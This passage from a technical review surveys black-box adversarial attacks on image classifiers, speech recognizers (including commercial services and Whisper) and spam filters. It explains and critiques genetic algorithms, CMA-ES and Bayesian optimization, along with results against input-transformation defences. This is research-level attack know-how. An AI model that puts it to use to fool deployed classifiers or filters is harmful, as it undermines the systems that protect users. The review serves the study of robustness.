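where FM_{i,k} is the feature map of filter k for the original image and FM^adv_{i,k} is the same map for the altered image. The maximum picks out the largest difference at each position. A second version averages over the filters instead.

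In one successful attack on ResNet, the difference began as a small spot and spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. In places it was nearly as large as the highest values the original image produced. The other successful attacks that Vargas and Su examined looked similar.

But many failed attacks looked much the same. In one, the difference faded almost completely before the last layer, as one might expect. In another, it spread as strongly as in the successful attack, but the network's confidence fell only from 99% to 52% and its answer did not change. In a third, it also spread strongly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. When Vargas and Su averaged the maps over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks, the main distinction they found was that the failed attacks tended to be farther from the centre of the image.

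The maps therefore show how one pixel can influence the whole network, but not why a particular pixel changes the predicted class. Even a strong effect in the last layer may still leave the correct class ahead. Vargas and Su suggest that successful attacks draw the network's attention away from the object, but they leave that hypothesis for later work.

Their second experiment is more informative about the effect of the pixel's position. For each successful attack, they applied the same perturbation to a different pixel of the original image, chosen either at random from the whole image or from the eight neighbours of the pixel that the attack had changed.

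| Success rate of the moved perturbation | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The same change almost never worked elsewhere in the image, so position matters. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields and not in individual pixels, since neighbouring pixels feed into many of the same positions in later layers. The similar rates for two very different networks support this explanation. But moving the change to a neighbouring pixel failed about two-thirds of the time, so the exact pixel still matters.

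This clustering could give differential evolution an advantage over choosing pixels at random. Once some candidates have gathered near a weak spot, the small differences between them produce children at nearby positions, where another success is about seven to ten times as likely as at a random position. Independent random tries cannot use this information, but even a simple search that kept its best pixel and tried the neighbours could.

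## Genetic algorithms on image classifiers, 2018 and 2019

The one-pixel attack searches over five numbers, while an attack that can change every pixel slightly has to search over far more (268,203 for Inception v3). Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *GenAttack* that a genetic algorithm can find adversarial images in a space of that size with a population of only six. Their attack is score-based and targeted, and it limits the L-infinity norm of the perturbation.

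### How GenAttack works

Each candidate is a perturbation of the whole image. The attack runs as follows:

1. Create six candidates by giving every entry a random value between −ε and ε.
2. Query the network with each candidate and compute its fitness. Stop if the network predicts the target class for any of them.
3. Copy the fittest candidate, the elite, unchanged into the next generation.
4. Draw two parents for each of the other five places. A candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to exp(F/τ), where F is its fitness and τ is a constant, the temperature. This rule is the softmax function, and a lower temperature makes it favour the fittest candidates more strongly.
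5. Build each child by taking every entry from one parent or the other.
6. Mutate the child. Each entry has a probability ρ of changing by a random amount between −αε and αε.
7. Clip every entry to the range from −ε to ε and return to step 2.

The fitness is the logarithm of the target class's odds:

F = log p_t − log Σ_{k≠t} p_k

Here p_t is the probability of the target class. Alzantot and colleagues included the other classes so that the search would also push their probabilities down. But all the probabilities add up to 1, so the other classes' probabilities sum to 1 − p_t, and this fitness ranks candidates exactly as p_t alone would. The logarithm does affect how strongly selection favours the fittest candidates. Raising p_t from 0.001 to 0.002 adds about 0.7 to the fitness, as does raising it from 0.01 to 0.02. This helps early in a targeted attack, when p_t is usually tiny.

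For ImageNet, the researchers made two additions. One was to evolve the noise on a 96×96 grid for each colour channel and then enlarge it to the size of the image, which cuts the number of values to evolve from 268,203 to 27,648. The enlargement interpolates between grid points, so neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts, without the sharp edges of tiles.

The other addition was to reduce the mutation rate and range when progress stalls:

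ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 · 0.9^m)
α = max(0.15, 0.4 · 0.9^m)

The counter m starts at zero and rises by one each time the elite's fitness fails to improve for 100 generations. At first, each mutation changes about half of the entries by up to 40% of the radius. Once m reaches 16, each mutation changes a tenth of them by up to 15%. Large changes help the search explore early on, but they are more likely to spoil a candidate close to success.

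### An error in the crossover formula

According to the formula that Alzantot and colleagues printed, the child takes each entry from the first parent with probability

p = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

If the parents have fitness −2 and −8, the fitter one gets a weight of −2 / −10 = 0.2, and the weaker one supplies 80% of the child. This reversal would affect the whole search, because parents always have negative fitness. Fitness is positive only when the target's probability exceeds 50%, and by then the attack has succeeded.

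The code that the UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory released as *GenAttack* (2018) avoids the error. It weights the parents by their softmax selection probabilities, which are always positive and larger for the fitter parent. At the code's default temperature of 0.3, the two rules compare as follows:

| Fitness of the two parents | Fitter parent's weight, printed formula | Fitter parent's weight, code |
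|---|---|---|
| −2 and −8 | 0.20 | almost 1 |
| −2 and −3 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| −2 and −2.3 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The published results probably come from the rule in the code. The code also differs from the paper in other ways. For example, it adds noise to only some entries of the first generation, and it waits for up to 300 generations without progress before reducing the mutations. It also clips only the image sent to the network and keeps the unclipped noise for breeding. Noise values can therefore drift beyond the radius, which leaves the corresponding pixels at their limit and moves the perturbation towards a corner.

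### Results against ZOO and other attacks

The main comparison was with ZOO (zeroth order optimization), a 2017 attack that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time because estimating the full gradient would take too many queries. It uses two queries to measure how changing a single pixel value affects the loss, adjusts that value, and moves on to another. It also uses a smaller search space and tries the more important coordinates first.

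Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from MNIST, 1,000 from CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet, with a random target class for each image. GenAttack had a budget of 100,000 queries on the two smaller datasets and 1,000,000 on ImageNet. The medians below cover successful attacks only.

| Dataset and radius | ZOO success rate | ZOO median queries | GenAttack success rate | GenAttack median queries |
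|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.30 | 98% | 2,118,222 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet, 0.05 | 18% | 2,611,456 | 100% | 11,081 |

On CIFAR-10, GenAttack needed about 2,568 times fewer queries than ZOO. This ratio exaggerates the advantage of genetic algorithms because ZOO minimizes the L2 size of the perturbation, while GenAttack stops at the first successful perturbation within its radius. The researchers set that radius to the average L-infinity size of ZOO's successful perturbations, which made the sizes comparable but did not make the tasks equally hard.

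ZOO was also a weak baseline by then, because the two newer attacks that Alzantot and colleagues list, NES and AutoZOOM, estimate gradients more efficiently. NES needed a median of 14,737 queries on Inception v3 at the same radius, so GenAttack's 11,081 was only 25% lower. AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO, needed 13,099, but that count isn't directly comparable because its perturbations changed some pixel values by as much as 0.75.

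### What made the difference on ImageNet

Alzantot and colleagues also ran the genetic algorithm on ImageNet without the low-resolution noise and the decaying mutations. It still succeeded on every image, but its median query count rose from 11,081 to 97,493, more than six times what NES needed. The genetic algorithm therefore needed fewer queries than NES only with the two additions. The researchers did not report the obvious next test, which would be to give NES the same low-resolution noise.

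One addition shrinks the search space and the other changes the optimizer, but the experiment does not measure their effects separately. In another test, the decaying mutation rate needed fewer queries than fixed rates, so the smaller space may not account for all of the improvement.

Alzantot's published instructions for the *GenAttack* code include an example in which both versions make a classifier label a picture of a squirrel as a "parking meter". The slower version took 74,171 queries and the faster one took 11,696. The slower version mutates 0.5% of the entries at a time, while the faster one mutates at least 10%, and each of its low-resolution values affects roughly ten values in the full image. If the paper's experiments used similar settings, part of the ninefold difference may come from a poorly chosen mutation rate in the slower version.

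### How close is it to random search?

The one-pixel attack used 400 candidates to search over five numbers, while GenAttack uses six candidates to search over 27,648. A larger population explores more widely and needs fewer generations, but each generation requires more queries. Alzantot and colleagues tested several sizes on 20 images and chose six as a reasonable balance. The commands for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in Alzantot's instructions use four candidates.

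With a population of six, each generation uses five queries, one for each new candidate, because the elite's score is already known. The median ImageNet attack therefore ran for about 2,216 generations.

This is close to random search, since the elite always survives and the best fitness therefore never falls. GenAttack differs only in that it can combine two candidates, but in practice it may often have only one worth using. Suppose the elite's fitness is 1 higher than that of each of the other five candidates. At a temperature of 0.3, the elite is 28 times as likely as any other candidate to be drawn as a parent. About 72% of the children then have the elite as both parents, so they are mutated copies of it.

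Crossover matters more when the candidates are nearly equal. If two candidates have each improved a different part of the perturbation, their child might inherit both improvements, whereas random search would have to find them one after the other. But random search can build on an improvement immediately, while GenAttack finishes the current generation first. Alzantot and colleagues did not test the attack without crossover, so their results don't show whether crossover saved any queries.

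### Defences that hide gradients

Some defences process the image before it reaches the network. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, also by rounding. As with PDFrate's votes, the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, but the network itself may be as easy to fool as before.

GenAttack does not need a gradient. It changes thousands of values at once, and some of them cross a rounding threshold and alter the network's output. Selection can work as long as some candidates score better than others. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one value slightly, but rounding usually erases the change, so the estimate is zero. On ImageNet, ZOO succeeded on 8% of images against bit-depth reduction and on none against JPEG compression.

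| Defence | Dataset | Radius | GenAttack success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| Bit-depth reduction | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| JPEG compression | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
| Total variance minimization | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 |
| None | ImageNet | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| Bit-depth reduction | ImageNet | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
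| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |

The defences still made the attack harder. Bit-depth reduction more than tripled the number of queries on CIFAR-10, and the tests against JPEG compression used three times the usual radius.

Total variance minimization also adds randomness. It drops half of the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest, so the same input gets a different score each time. Alzantot and colleagues averaged the fitness of each candidate over 32 queries, which accounts for most of the queries the attack needed. They counted a success only if the network gave the target label three times in a row. Without retraining, the network's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80% to 40% under the defence.

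These results do not show that the genetic algorithm found examples that gradient-based attacks could not. Alzantot and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access can attack successfully by computing the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. They also argue that black-box attacks based on gradient estimates cannot be applied directly to such defences, but ZOO is the only such attack they tested. NES changes all the pixels at once, so its probes should also cross rounding thresholds.

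GenAttack also did well against ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made for other networks. It succeeded on 95% of ImageNet images with a median of 21,966 queries, about twice as many as without the defence. The training prepares a network for examples transferred from other networks, but GenAttack searches for weaknesses in the network itself. The researchers did not test a network trained on PGD examples made for itself, which would have been a harder target.

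An attack that doesn't use gradients can still perform poorly if the classifier's scores are a poor guide for its search. In *BreakingBED*, Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021) ran GenAttack against binary neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are restricted to +1 or −1 to save memory. After 200 generations at a radius of 8/255, an ordinary ResNet18 gave the target label for 14.52% of ImageNet images, compared with 0.64% for a binary version.

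The noise cut the binary network's accuracy from 49.10% to 13.06% but rarely made it predict the chosen class. Vemparala and colleagues attribute this resistance to the network's coarse weights and signals. However, the attack's 200 generations used only about 1,000 queries, far fewer than GenAttack usually needed on ImageNet, so a longer search might have done better.

### POBA-GA

Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, used a genetic algorithm to make the perturbation smaller as well as to find one that works. Their main attack is untargeted and has no fixed radius. Until the first success, the fitness is simply the margin. After that, it becomes

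fitness = margin − 3 · (size of the perturbation / largest size in the population at the first success)

so the search stops looking only for a wrong label and begins to favour smaller perturbations. Chen and colleagues measure size with an S-shaped function of each pixel's change, which they consider closer to human perception than the L2 norm. In a test with 5,000 queries per image, using this measure in the fitness reduced the final L2 size by about a quarter compared with using L2 itself. The success rate was 96% either way.

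POBA-GA also lets parents compete with their children for survival. Its generations are larger than GenAttack's, with 20 children on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. On VGG19, an ImageNet network, it needed an average of 536 queries to find its first adversarial example, compared with 1,686 for AutoZOOM. It succeeded on 96% of images and AutoZOOM on all of them, so the query averages may cover different images. POBA-GA's final perturbations were about a quarter the size of AutoZOOM's but about 26 times the size of those from Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack.

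An average of 536 queries is only about 11 generations, and the 78 that POBA-GA needed on CIFAR-10 are about four. Evolution had few generations to improve the attack, so the varied random noise in the first generation probably accounts for much of the success.

The mutations are also limited because they only multiply some of the pixel changes by factors between 0 and 2. This can strengthen or weaken a change, but it cannot reverse its direction or alter a pixel that the candidate has not changed. Only crossover with a candidate that already has the right change can do that.

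The printed formula for choosing parents divides each candidate's fitness by the population's total. Before the first success every fitness is negative, so the worst candidates get the highest probabilities, as in GenAttack's crossover. Two candidates with fitnesses of −0.2 and −0.8 would have probabilities of 20% and 80%. The attack may still work because the competition for survival favours fitter candidates, or the experiments may not have used the printed rule.

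Chen and colleagues also retrained VGG19 on examples from five gradient attacks. POBA-GA still succeeded on 88% of images, while the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 99% to 22%. When they trained on POBA-GA's own examples, its success rate fell to 34%. POBA-GA's much larger perturbations may explain these results, which is a simpler explanation than that it finds a different kind of example. The 22% is also suspiciously low. Carlini and Wagner's attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so if run properly it should usually succeed against the retrained network, if necessary with a larger perturbation.

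### MGAAttack

*MGAAttack* (2020) reports a much lower query count, with a success rate above 99.90% for untargeted attacks on VGG19 using 16 queries. It combines score-based search with transfer from a substitute network, and searches a discrete set of perturbations instead of a continuous range.

The optimizer is a microbial genetic algorithm, named after the way bacteria pass genes to one another. It compares two candidates, overwrites some of the loser's entries with the winner's, and then mutates the loser, leaving the winner unchanged. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) describes a later attack that uses the same algorithm and starts from adversarial examples made with full access to a network.

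A genetic algorithm can test only a few children with 16 queries. MGAAttack's success must therefore depend mostly on the substitute network, which provides perturbations that already fool the target or come close. Random search might work as well from such a good starting point. The 16 queries are also not comparable with GenAttack's 11,081, because those are for a targeted attack that starts from noise.

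## Evolutionary attacks on speech recognition, 2017 to 2026

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace a sound wave. Speech recognizers commonly use 16,000 samples per second, so a two-second clip has 32,000 numbers that an attack can change. This is slightly more than GenAttack evolves for an ImageNet picture.

Early gradient attacks had trouble with audio because most recognizers first measure the frequencies in each short slice of sound and condense them into a few coefficients. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 attack that could not compute gradients through this conversion, so it produced adversarial spectrograms (charts of frequency over time) but no adversarial recordings.

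*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner showed how to pass gradients through the conversion from audio to acoustic features. With full access to the model, their attack produced the chosen transcript every time. Evolutionary attacks were therefore useful mainly to attackers without that access.

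### Single spoken commands

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava attacked a small network that recognizes ten commands, such as "yes", "stop" and "left", in one-second clips. Their algorithm closely resembles GenAttack, which Alzantot helped develop later that year, except that each candidate is an altered recording.

The attack keeps the noise quiet by altering only some of the samples, and only the 8 least significant of each sample's 16 bits. Those bits cover 256 of the 65,536 possible values, so a sample changes by less than 0.4% of the full range, a radius of about 0.004, compared with GenAttack's 0.05 on ImageNet. However, most speech uses only part of the range, so the noise can still be noticeable in a quiet recording.

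The researchers tried to turn 500 clips into each of the nine other commands, with up to 500 generations per attempt. They succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 cases. The median time was 37 seconds, but the paper gives no query counts.

In a listening test, 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips. They chose the original word 89% of the time, the target word 0.6% of the time and something else 9.4% of the time. Alzantot and colleagues don't say how often people mislabel the unaltered clips, so ordinary mishearing may explain some of the 9.4%.

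### Why whole sentences are harder

The command classifier can give only nine wrong answers, but a transcription system can output almost any string of letters. A targeted attack on the transcription system has to produce every letter of the target phrase in order, and it has more audio samples to change.

Taori and colleagues attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, a system designed by Baidu. The system divides each second of audio into 50 frames and gives every frame a probability for each letter, a space and a blank. The simplest way to read the transcript is to take the most likely symbol in each frame, merge adjacent repeats and delete the blanks. With "–" for the blank, "aab––b" becomes "abb".

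Many frame sequences, called alignments, produce the same text. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds up their probabilities:

Pr(p) = Σ_π Π_i y_i(π_i)

Here p is the target phrase, π runs over all alignments that produce it, and y_i(π_i) is the probability of π's symbol in frame i. Suppose a clip has two frames, each with a probability of 0.6 for "a" and 0.3 for the blank, "–". The alignments "aa", "a–" and "–a" all produce the phrase "a", so its probability is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.72.

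The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. It can improve long before the transcript changes, so an evolutionary search can use it to select among candidates that produce the same transcript. But computing it requires the probabilities for every frame, which commercial services do not usually return.

### Mutation first, gradient estimates last

Taori and colleagues start their genetic algorithm with copies of the original recording and use the negative CTC loss as fitness. A filter restricts the mutation noise to frequencies above 7,000 hertz, which people hear less well.

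Their main change to the genetic algorithm is "momentum mutation", which adjusts the mutation probability p after each generation:

p_new = α · p_old + β / |current best score − previous best score|

The constants α and β control how much the mutation probability p depends on its previous value and on recent progress. When the score barely changes, p rises, which may help the search escape a local peak. GenAttack instead reduces mutation when progress stalls. Taori and colleagues say their rule converges faster than a constant probability, but they give no figures.

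Once the transcript is within two single-letter edits of the target, the attack switches from evolving candidates to estimating gradients, because only a few changes in specific parts of the recording will still help and random mutations rarely produce them. A full gradient estimate for a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries, so the attack measures the effect of changing 100 randomly chosen audio samples, adjusts the recording and repeats.

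The test used 100 recordings, each with a random two-word target. Within 1,000 generations, 22% of the transcripts matched their targets exactly, rising to 35% within 3,000. The average edit distance was 2.3 letters. The paper also reports transcript similarity of 89.25%, but it calculates this by dividing the edit distance by the length of the original transcript instead of the target. For a ten-letter target, 2.3 errors would mean a similarity of 77%.

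The altered audio had a 94.6% correlation with the original, which sounds closer than it is. A more informative measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems*, define as

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the original audio / power of the noise)

in decibels (dB). At 10 dB the noise has a tenth of the power of the speech, and at 20 dB a hundredth. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, a correlation of 94.6% corresponds to about 9 dB. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack reached 99.9%, or about 27 dB.

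Taori and colleagues say that the two phases work better together than either does alone, but they don't report separate results. A comparison by Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021; not the BlackboxBench group), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, gives some reason to doubt the value of the genetic phase. With up to 200,000 queries per recording, the attack by Taori and colleagues succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts, while an attack based on gradient estimation succeeded in 19 at a similar noise level. Some of the researchers who ran the comparison had also designed the gradient-estimation attack, so they may have tuned it more carefully.

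### Searching for errors and quiet noise together

*Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018) describes an untargeted attack that needs only the system's final transcript. The attack tries to make the transcript as wrong as possible, measured by edit distance, while keeping the audio's frequency coefficients close to those of the original.

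These goals conflict because louder noise usually causes more errors. POBA-GA handled a similar conflict with a weighted fitness score. Khare and colleagues avoided choosing a weight by using NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002 that ranks candidates by non-dominated sorting. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Take three invented candidates:

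| Candidate | Acoustic distance (lower is better) | Edit distance (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 7 |

B dominates C because it sounds closer to the original and causes more errors. A is the quietest but causes the fewest errors, so it neither dominates the others nor is dominated by them. A and B therefore form the first front, and C goes into the second. If there is room for only two candidates, the algorithm keeps A and B. When a front has more members than the remaining places, the algorithm keeps those that differ most from their neighbours, which preserves a range of trade-offs.

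The attack ran for at most 50 generations and kept 30 candidates in each. It produced children by averaging two parents with equal or two-to-one weights. Averaging two unrelated noise patterns makes the result quieter, so this crossover helps with the acoustic objective even without selection.

Khare and colleagues tested DeepSpeech and Kaldi, another open-source recognizer, and compared NSGA-II with a simpler multi-objective genetic algorithm:

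| Average word errors, untargeted | DeepSpeech | Kaldi |
|---|---|---|
| Original audio | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Simpler algorithm | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| NSGA-II | 3.7 | 4.68 |

The paper calls these figures word error rates, which are normally errors divided by the number of words in the sentence. But they appear to be error counts, since the paper also describes some of them as a number of words from the target. The paper's headline figure of 980% is the increase from 0.5 to 5.4. Neither algorithm was consistently better.

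In targeted attacks with NSGA-II, DeepSpeech's transcripts differed from the target by an average of 1.5 word errors according to the results table, or 1.0 according to the text. The paper gives no exact-match rate. It reports 5.0 word errors for the method of Taori and colleagues on the same task. The original and target sentences were only about five or six words apart, so that method made almost no progress, possibly because it ran for far fewer than 3,000 generations.

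Evolution may have contributed little to some of the untargeted errors. Recordings evolved against Kaldi caused 3.6 word errors on DeepSpeech, almost as many as recordings that NSGA-II evolved against DeepSpeech itself. Khare and colleagues don't report testing random noise of the same loudness, which would show how much selection contributed.

### Particle swarms and commercial services

Particle swarm optimization moves a group of candidates through the search space, adjusting each one's velocity towards the best point it has visited and the best point any of them has found. SirenAttack (2020) applied this method to audio. Zheng and colleagues list its success rate against speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking, as 100% with about 7,500 queries. They list its attack on transcription as using gradients, so its success there doesn't show that particle swarms are enough on their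 own.

Their own attack, Occam, targets commercial services and uses only the final transcript. Like most label-only attacks, it starts from an input that already succeeds, in this case speech that says the target command:

1. Generate the command with a text-to-speech service.
2. Blend it with the original recording until the transcript is about to stop matching the target.
3. Divide the samples into groups. Use CMA-ES to propose 30 changes to one group while the rest of the recording stays fixed. Keep a change if the transcript still matches and the audio is closer to the original.
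4. Do the same for the other groups, then return to step 2.

This approach is called cooperative co-evolution because each group evolves separately but the attack tests it as part of the whole recording. Occam can group samples by time, at random or by the variances that CMA-ES has learned. It favours whichever method has recently made the most progress and adjusts the number of groups in the same way.

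Zheng and colleagues attacked Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek with ten commands each. Occam always succeeded, but so did every attack that started from the synthesized command, because the starting point already counted as a success. The noise level is therefore the useful comparison:

| Average SNR in dB | Commercial services, targeted | DeepSpeech, targeted | Commercial services, untargeted |
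|---|---|---|---|
| Occam | 14.37 | 12.65 | 32.36 |
| CMA-ES without groups | 7.11 | 0.85 | 31.03 |
| Differential evolution | 6.37 | −0.73 | 17.90 |
| Boundary attack, a random walk | 8.53 | 5.41 | 24.55 |

The targeted attacks used 30,000 queries per recording on the commercial services (10,000 on Google) and up to 200,000 on DeepSpeech. The untargeted attacks used 200.

All four methods could change any sample, so the large differences in the targeted tests came from the optimizer. On the commercial services, grouping cut the noise power to about a fifth. Without groups, CMA-ES did worse than a random walk. Grouping made little difference in the easier untargeted task.

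Zheng and colleagues simplify the covariance matrix in CMA-ES to a diagonal one, so the algorithm can learn how much to change each sample but not which samples should change together. It must therefore beat differential evolution for some reason other than the one they suggest, which is that it learns how samples depend on one another.

Occam starts from a synthesized command, and listeners can sometimes hear traces of it in the final audio. In a test with 37 volunteers, listeners reported hearing speech behind the music in 37% of responses to the iFlytek examples, and identified more than half of the command on first hearing in 14%.

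### No obvious tiles for sound

The basic genetic algorithm needed few changes to move from images to spoken commands, which also involved a short list of classes with a score for each. For whole sentences, researchers had to replace the class scores with CTC loss or edit distance, or start the search from the target speech. They also lacked the low-resolution perturbations that had helped GenAttack on ImageNet.

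Zheng and colleagues say that this technique does not apply to audio because it interpolates in two dimensions and a recording has only one, but interpolation also works in one dimension. The bigger problem is probably that sound waves oscillate, so a useful change may have to reverse direction within a few samples, whereas neighbouring pixels often benefit from the same change. Suppose an attack on 16 kHz audio evolves one value for every 16 samples and interpolates between them. It then controls 1,000 values per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 500 hertz, and much of the information that distinguishes speech sounds lies higher.

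Occam divides the audio samples into groups so that it changes fewer at once, but it still has to search all of them eventually. A closer counterpart to tiles would use a single number to control a whole speech sound.

### Evolving phonemes instead of samples

Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, search such a space with an attack called GATAS. They use a text-to-speech model that represents each phoneme, or basic speech sound, as 512 numbers. The attack mixes these with random numbers of similar size:

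h′ = (1 − κ) · h + κ · h_noise

Here h is the original representation of a phoneme, h_noise is a random representation, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. The search evolves only κ, which has one value per phoneme, so it has to find perhaps 30 numbers for a short sentence instead of tens of thousands. The model then turns the altered phonemes into speech.

The optimizer uses non-dominated sorting, as NSGA-II does, to balance the number of changed words against audio quality. The target was the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and the attack was untargeted. The researchers also ran the same optimizer on the waveform and compared both with PGD:

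| | GATAS | Waveform evolution | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Listeners' rating of audio quality, out of 5 | 4.81 | 1.24 | 3.73 |
| Characters changed in the transcript | about 5% | about 70% | about 16% |
| Average queries | 5,067 | 7,039 | 200 |
| Average time in seconds | 222 | 362 | 16 |

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues conclude that the difference is "structural, not algorithmic". Both versions used the same optimizer, so the comparison does show that the search space matters, but the waveform version may have been unusually weak. It mixes the recording with noise using weights that start at random values between 0 and 1, so its first candidates are extremely noisy. Mutation changes about one weight per child, so if each audio sample has its own weight, 100 generations would remove very little of that noise. The experiment also tests only one optimizer in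 the phoneme space, so it cannot show that the choice of algorithm is unimportant there.

The comparison with PGD is also uneven. GATAS produced better-sounding audio but changed the transcript less, and any change counted as a success. PGD ran for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping when it succeeded, so it may have added more noise than necessary.

Whisper's new transcripts also may not all have been wrong. In one example, "a pound of sugar" became "a town of Shubber", but altering the phonemes might have made the speech sound more like that to people too. Listeners rated the clarity and coherence of the recordings, but Wilbrand Peña and colleagues, unlike Khare and colleagues, did not ask them to write down what they heard.

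On this evidence, evolutionary search can compete with PGD on sound quality if it searches a suitable space, but it needs about 25 times as many queries. Other attacks on Whisper do not need a new search for each recording. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies a short, pre-trained sound that can make Whisper end its transcript early on many different recordings.

GATAS produces a new utterance, whereas the usual PGD attack adds a small perturbation to an existing recording, so the two produce different kinds of examples. The difference comes from the search space, as it does with the evolved CPPN images. An attacker with full access could probably run PGD on the phoneme weights, since both the speech generator and Whisper are neural networks, but Wilbrand Peña and colleagues did not try this.

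## Bayesian optimization over a few parameters, 2017 to 2019

GATAS, the attack that evolved phonemes, searched over only about 30 numbers for a short sentence, but it still used some 5,000 queries per recording. Bayesian optimization suits problems where an attacker can make far fewer queries. For example, a spammer who tests messages against an email filter has to send one for every query and may lose the account, and one run of a driving simulator can take 40 seconds.

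### Predicting scores with a Gaussian process

Let θ be the list of numbers that defines a perturbation. A Gaussian process treats the unknown score at each θ as a Gaussian random variable and assumes that nearby points have similar scores. The kernel, a function of two points, sets how similar. The attacks below that name their kernel use the Matérn 5/2:

k(θ, θ′) = (1 + √5·r/ℓ + 5r²/(3ℓ²)) · exp(−√5·r/ℓ)

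Here r is the Euclidean distance between the points and ℓ is a length scale, which the algorithm fits to the data. The kernel is 1 when the points coincide, 0.52 when they are ℓ apart, 0.14 at 2ℓ and 0.03 at 3ℓ.

Suppose the attacker has tried n perturbations, Θ, and received the scores v. Before any queries, the process expects a score of zero everywhere. Afterwards, its prediction for a new θ has this mean and variance:

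μ(θ) = k(θ, Θ) (K + σ²I)⁻¹ v
s²(θ) = k(θ, θ) − k(θ, Θ) (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(Θ, θ)

K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between all pairs of past queries, k(θ, Θ) contains the kernel values between θ and each past query, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of any noise in the scores.

For example, if the only past query scored 0.40 and there is no noise, the predicted mean at a distance of ℓ from that query is 0.52 × 0.40 = 0.21, and the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.52²) = 0.85. At 3ℓ, the mean is almost back to 0 and the standard deviation is almost back to 1, so the query has almost no effect on the surrogate's prediction there.

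### Choosing the next query

The most common rule for choosing a query is expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a candidate would raise the best score so far, where a candidate that fails to raise it counts as zero:

EI(θ) = (μ − v_best) · Φ(z) + s · φ(z), with z = (μ − v_best) / s

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of a standard Gaussian. The first term favours points with a high predicted score, and the second favours points where the surrogate's prediction is uncertain.

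For example, an attacker might score patterns painted on a road by how far they turn a car's steering to the left, with turns to the right counting as negative. The best pattern so far scores 0.10, and there are two candidates:

| | Similar to the best pattern | Unlike anything tried |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 0.10 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Chance of beating 0.10 | 50% | 37% |
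| Average gain if it does | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Expected improvement | 0.020 | 0.076 |

The attacker queries the unfamiliar pattern. It is less likely to set a new record, but the record would probably be much higher.

### Why it struggles with many queries or many dimensions

Solving the equations for the mean and variance takes time proportional to the cube of the number of queries. That is about a million steps for 100 queries and a trillion for 10,000, roughly as many queries as GenAttack needed on ImageNet. The attack also has to update the surrogate after every query. Approximations such as sparse Gaussian processes reduce the cost.

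The other difficulty is that the kernel depends only on distance. If every entry of θ runs from 0 to 1, two random points in d dimensions are typically about √(d/6) apart. In four dimensions, that is about 0.8, and the distances vary enough that some past queries are much more relevant to a candidate than others. With the 268,203 inputs of Inception v3, the typical distance is 211, and almost all pairs are within 1 of that. Past queries therefore have almost no influence on the surrogate's prediction at a random point if ℓ is much shorter than 211, and about equal influence if ℓ is longer. Either way, the surrogate's prediction is nearly the same for every untried random point.

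For this reason, Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, call a direct search of that space practically infeasible and search a coarser grid of pixels instead.

### Spam filters and handwritten digits

Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, attacked three spam filters they had trained on a public dataset of 4,601 emails. Each filter's input was 55 numbers describing an email. The attack could change any of these numbers as long as the sizes of the changes, whose sum is the L1 norm of the perturbation, totalled at most a budget C.

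They chose queries using an upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple κ of the standard deviation to the predicted mean. In the road example, this rule also picks the unfamiliar pattern if κ is above 0.4.

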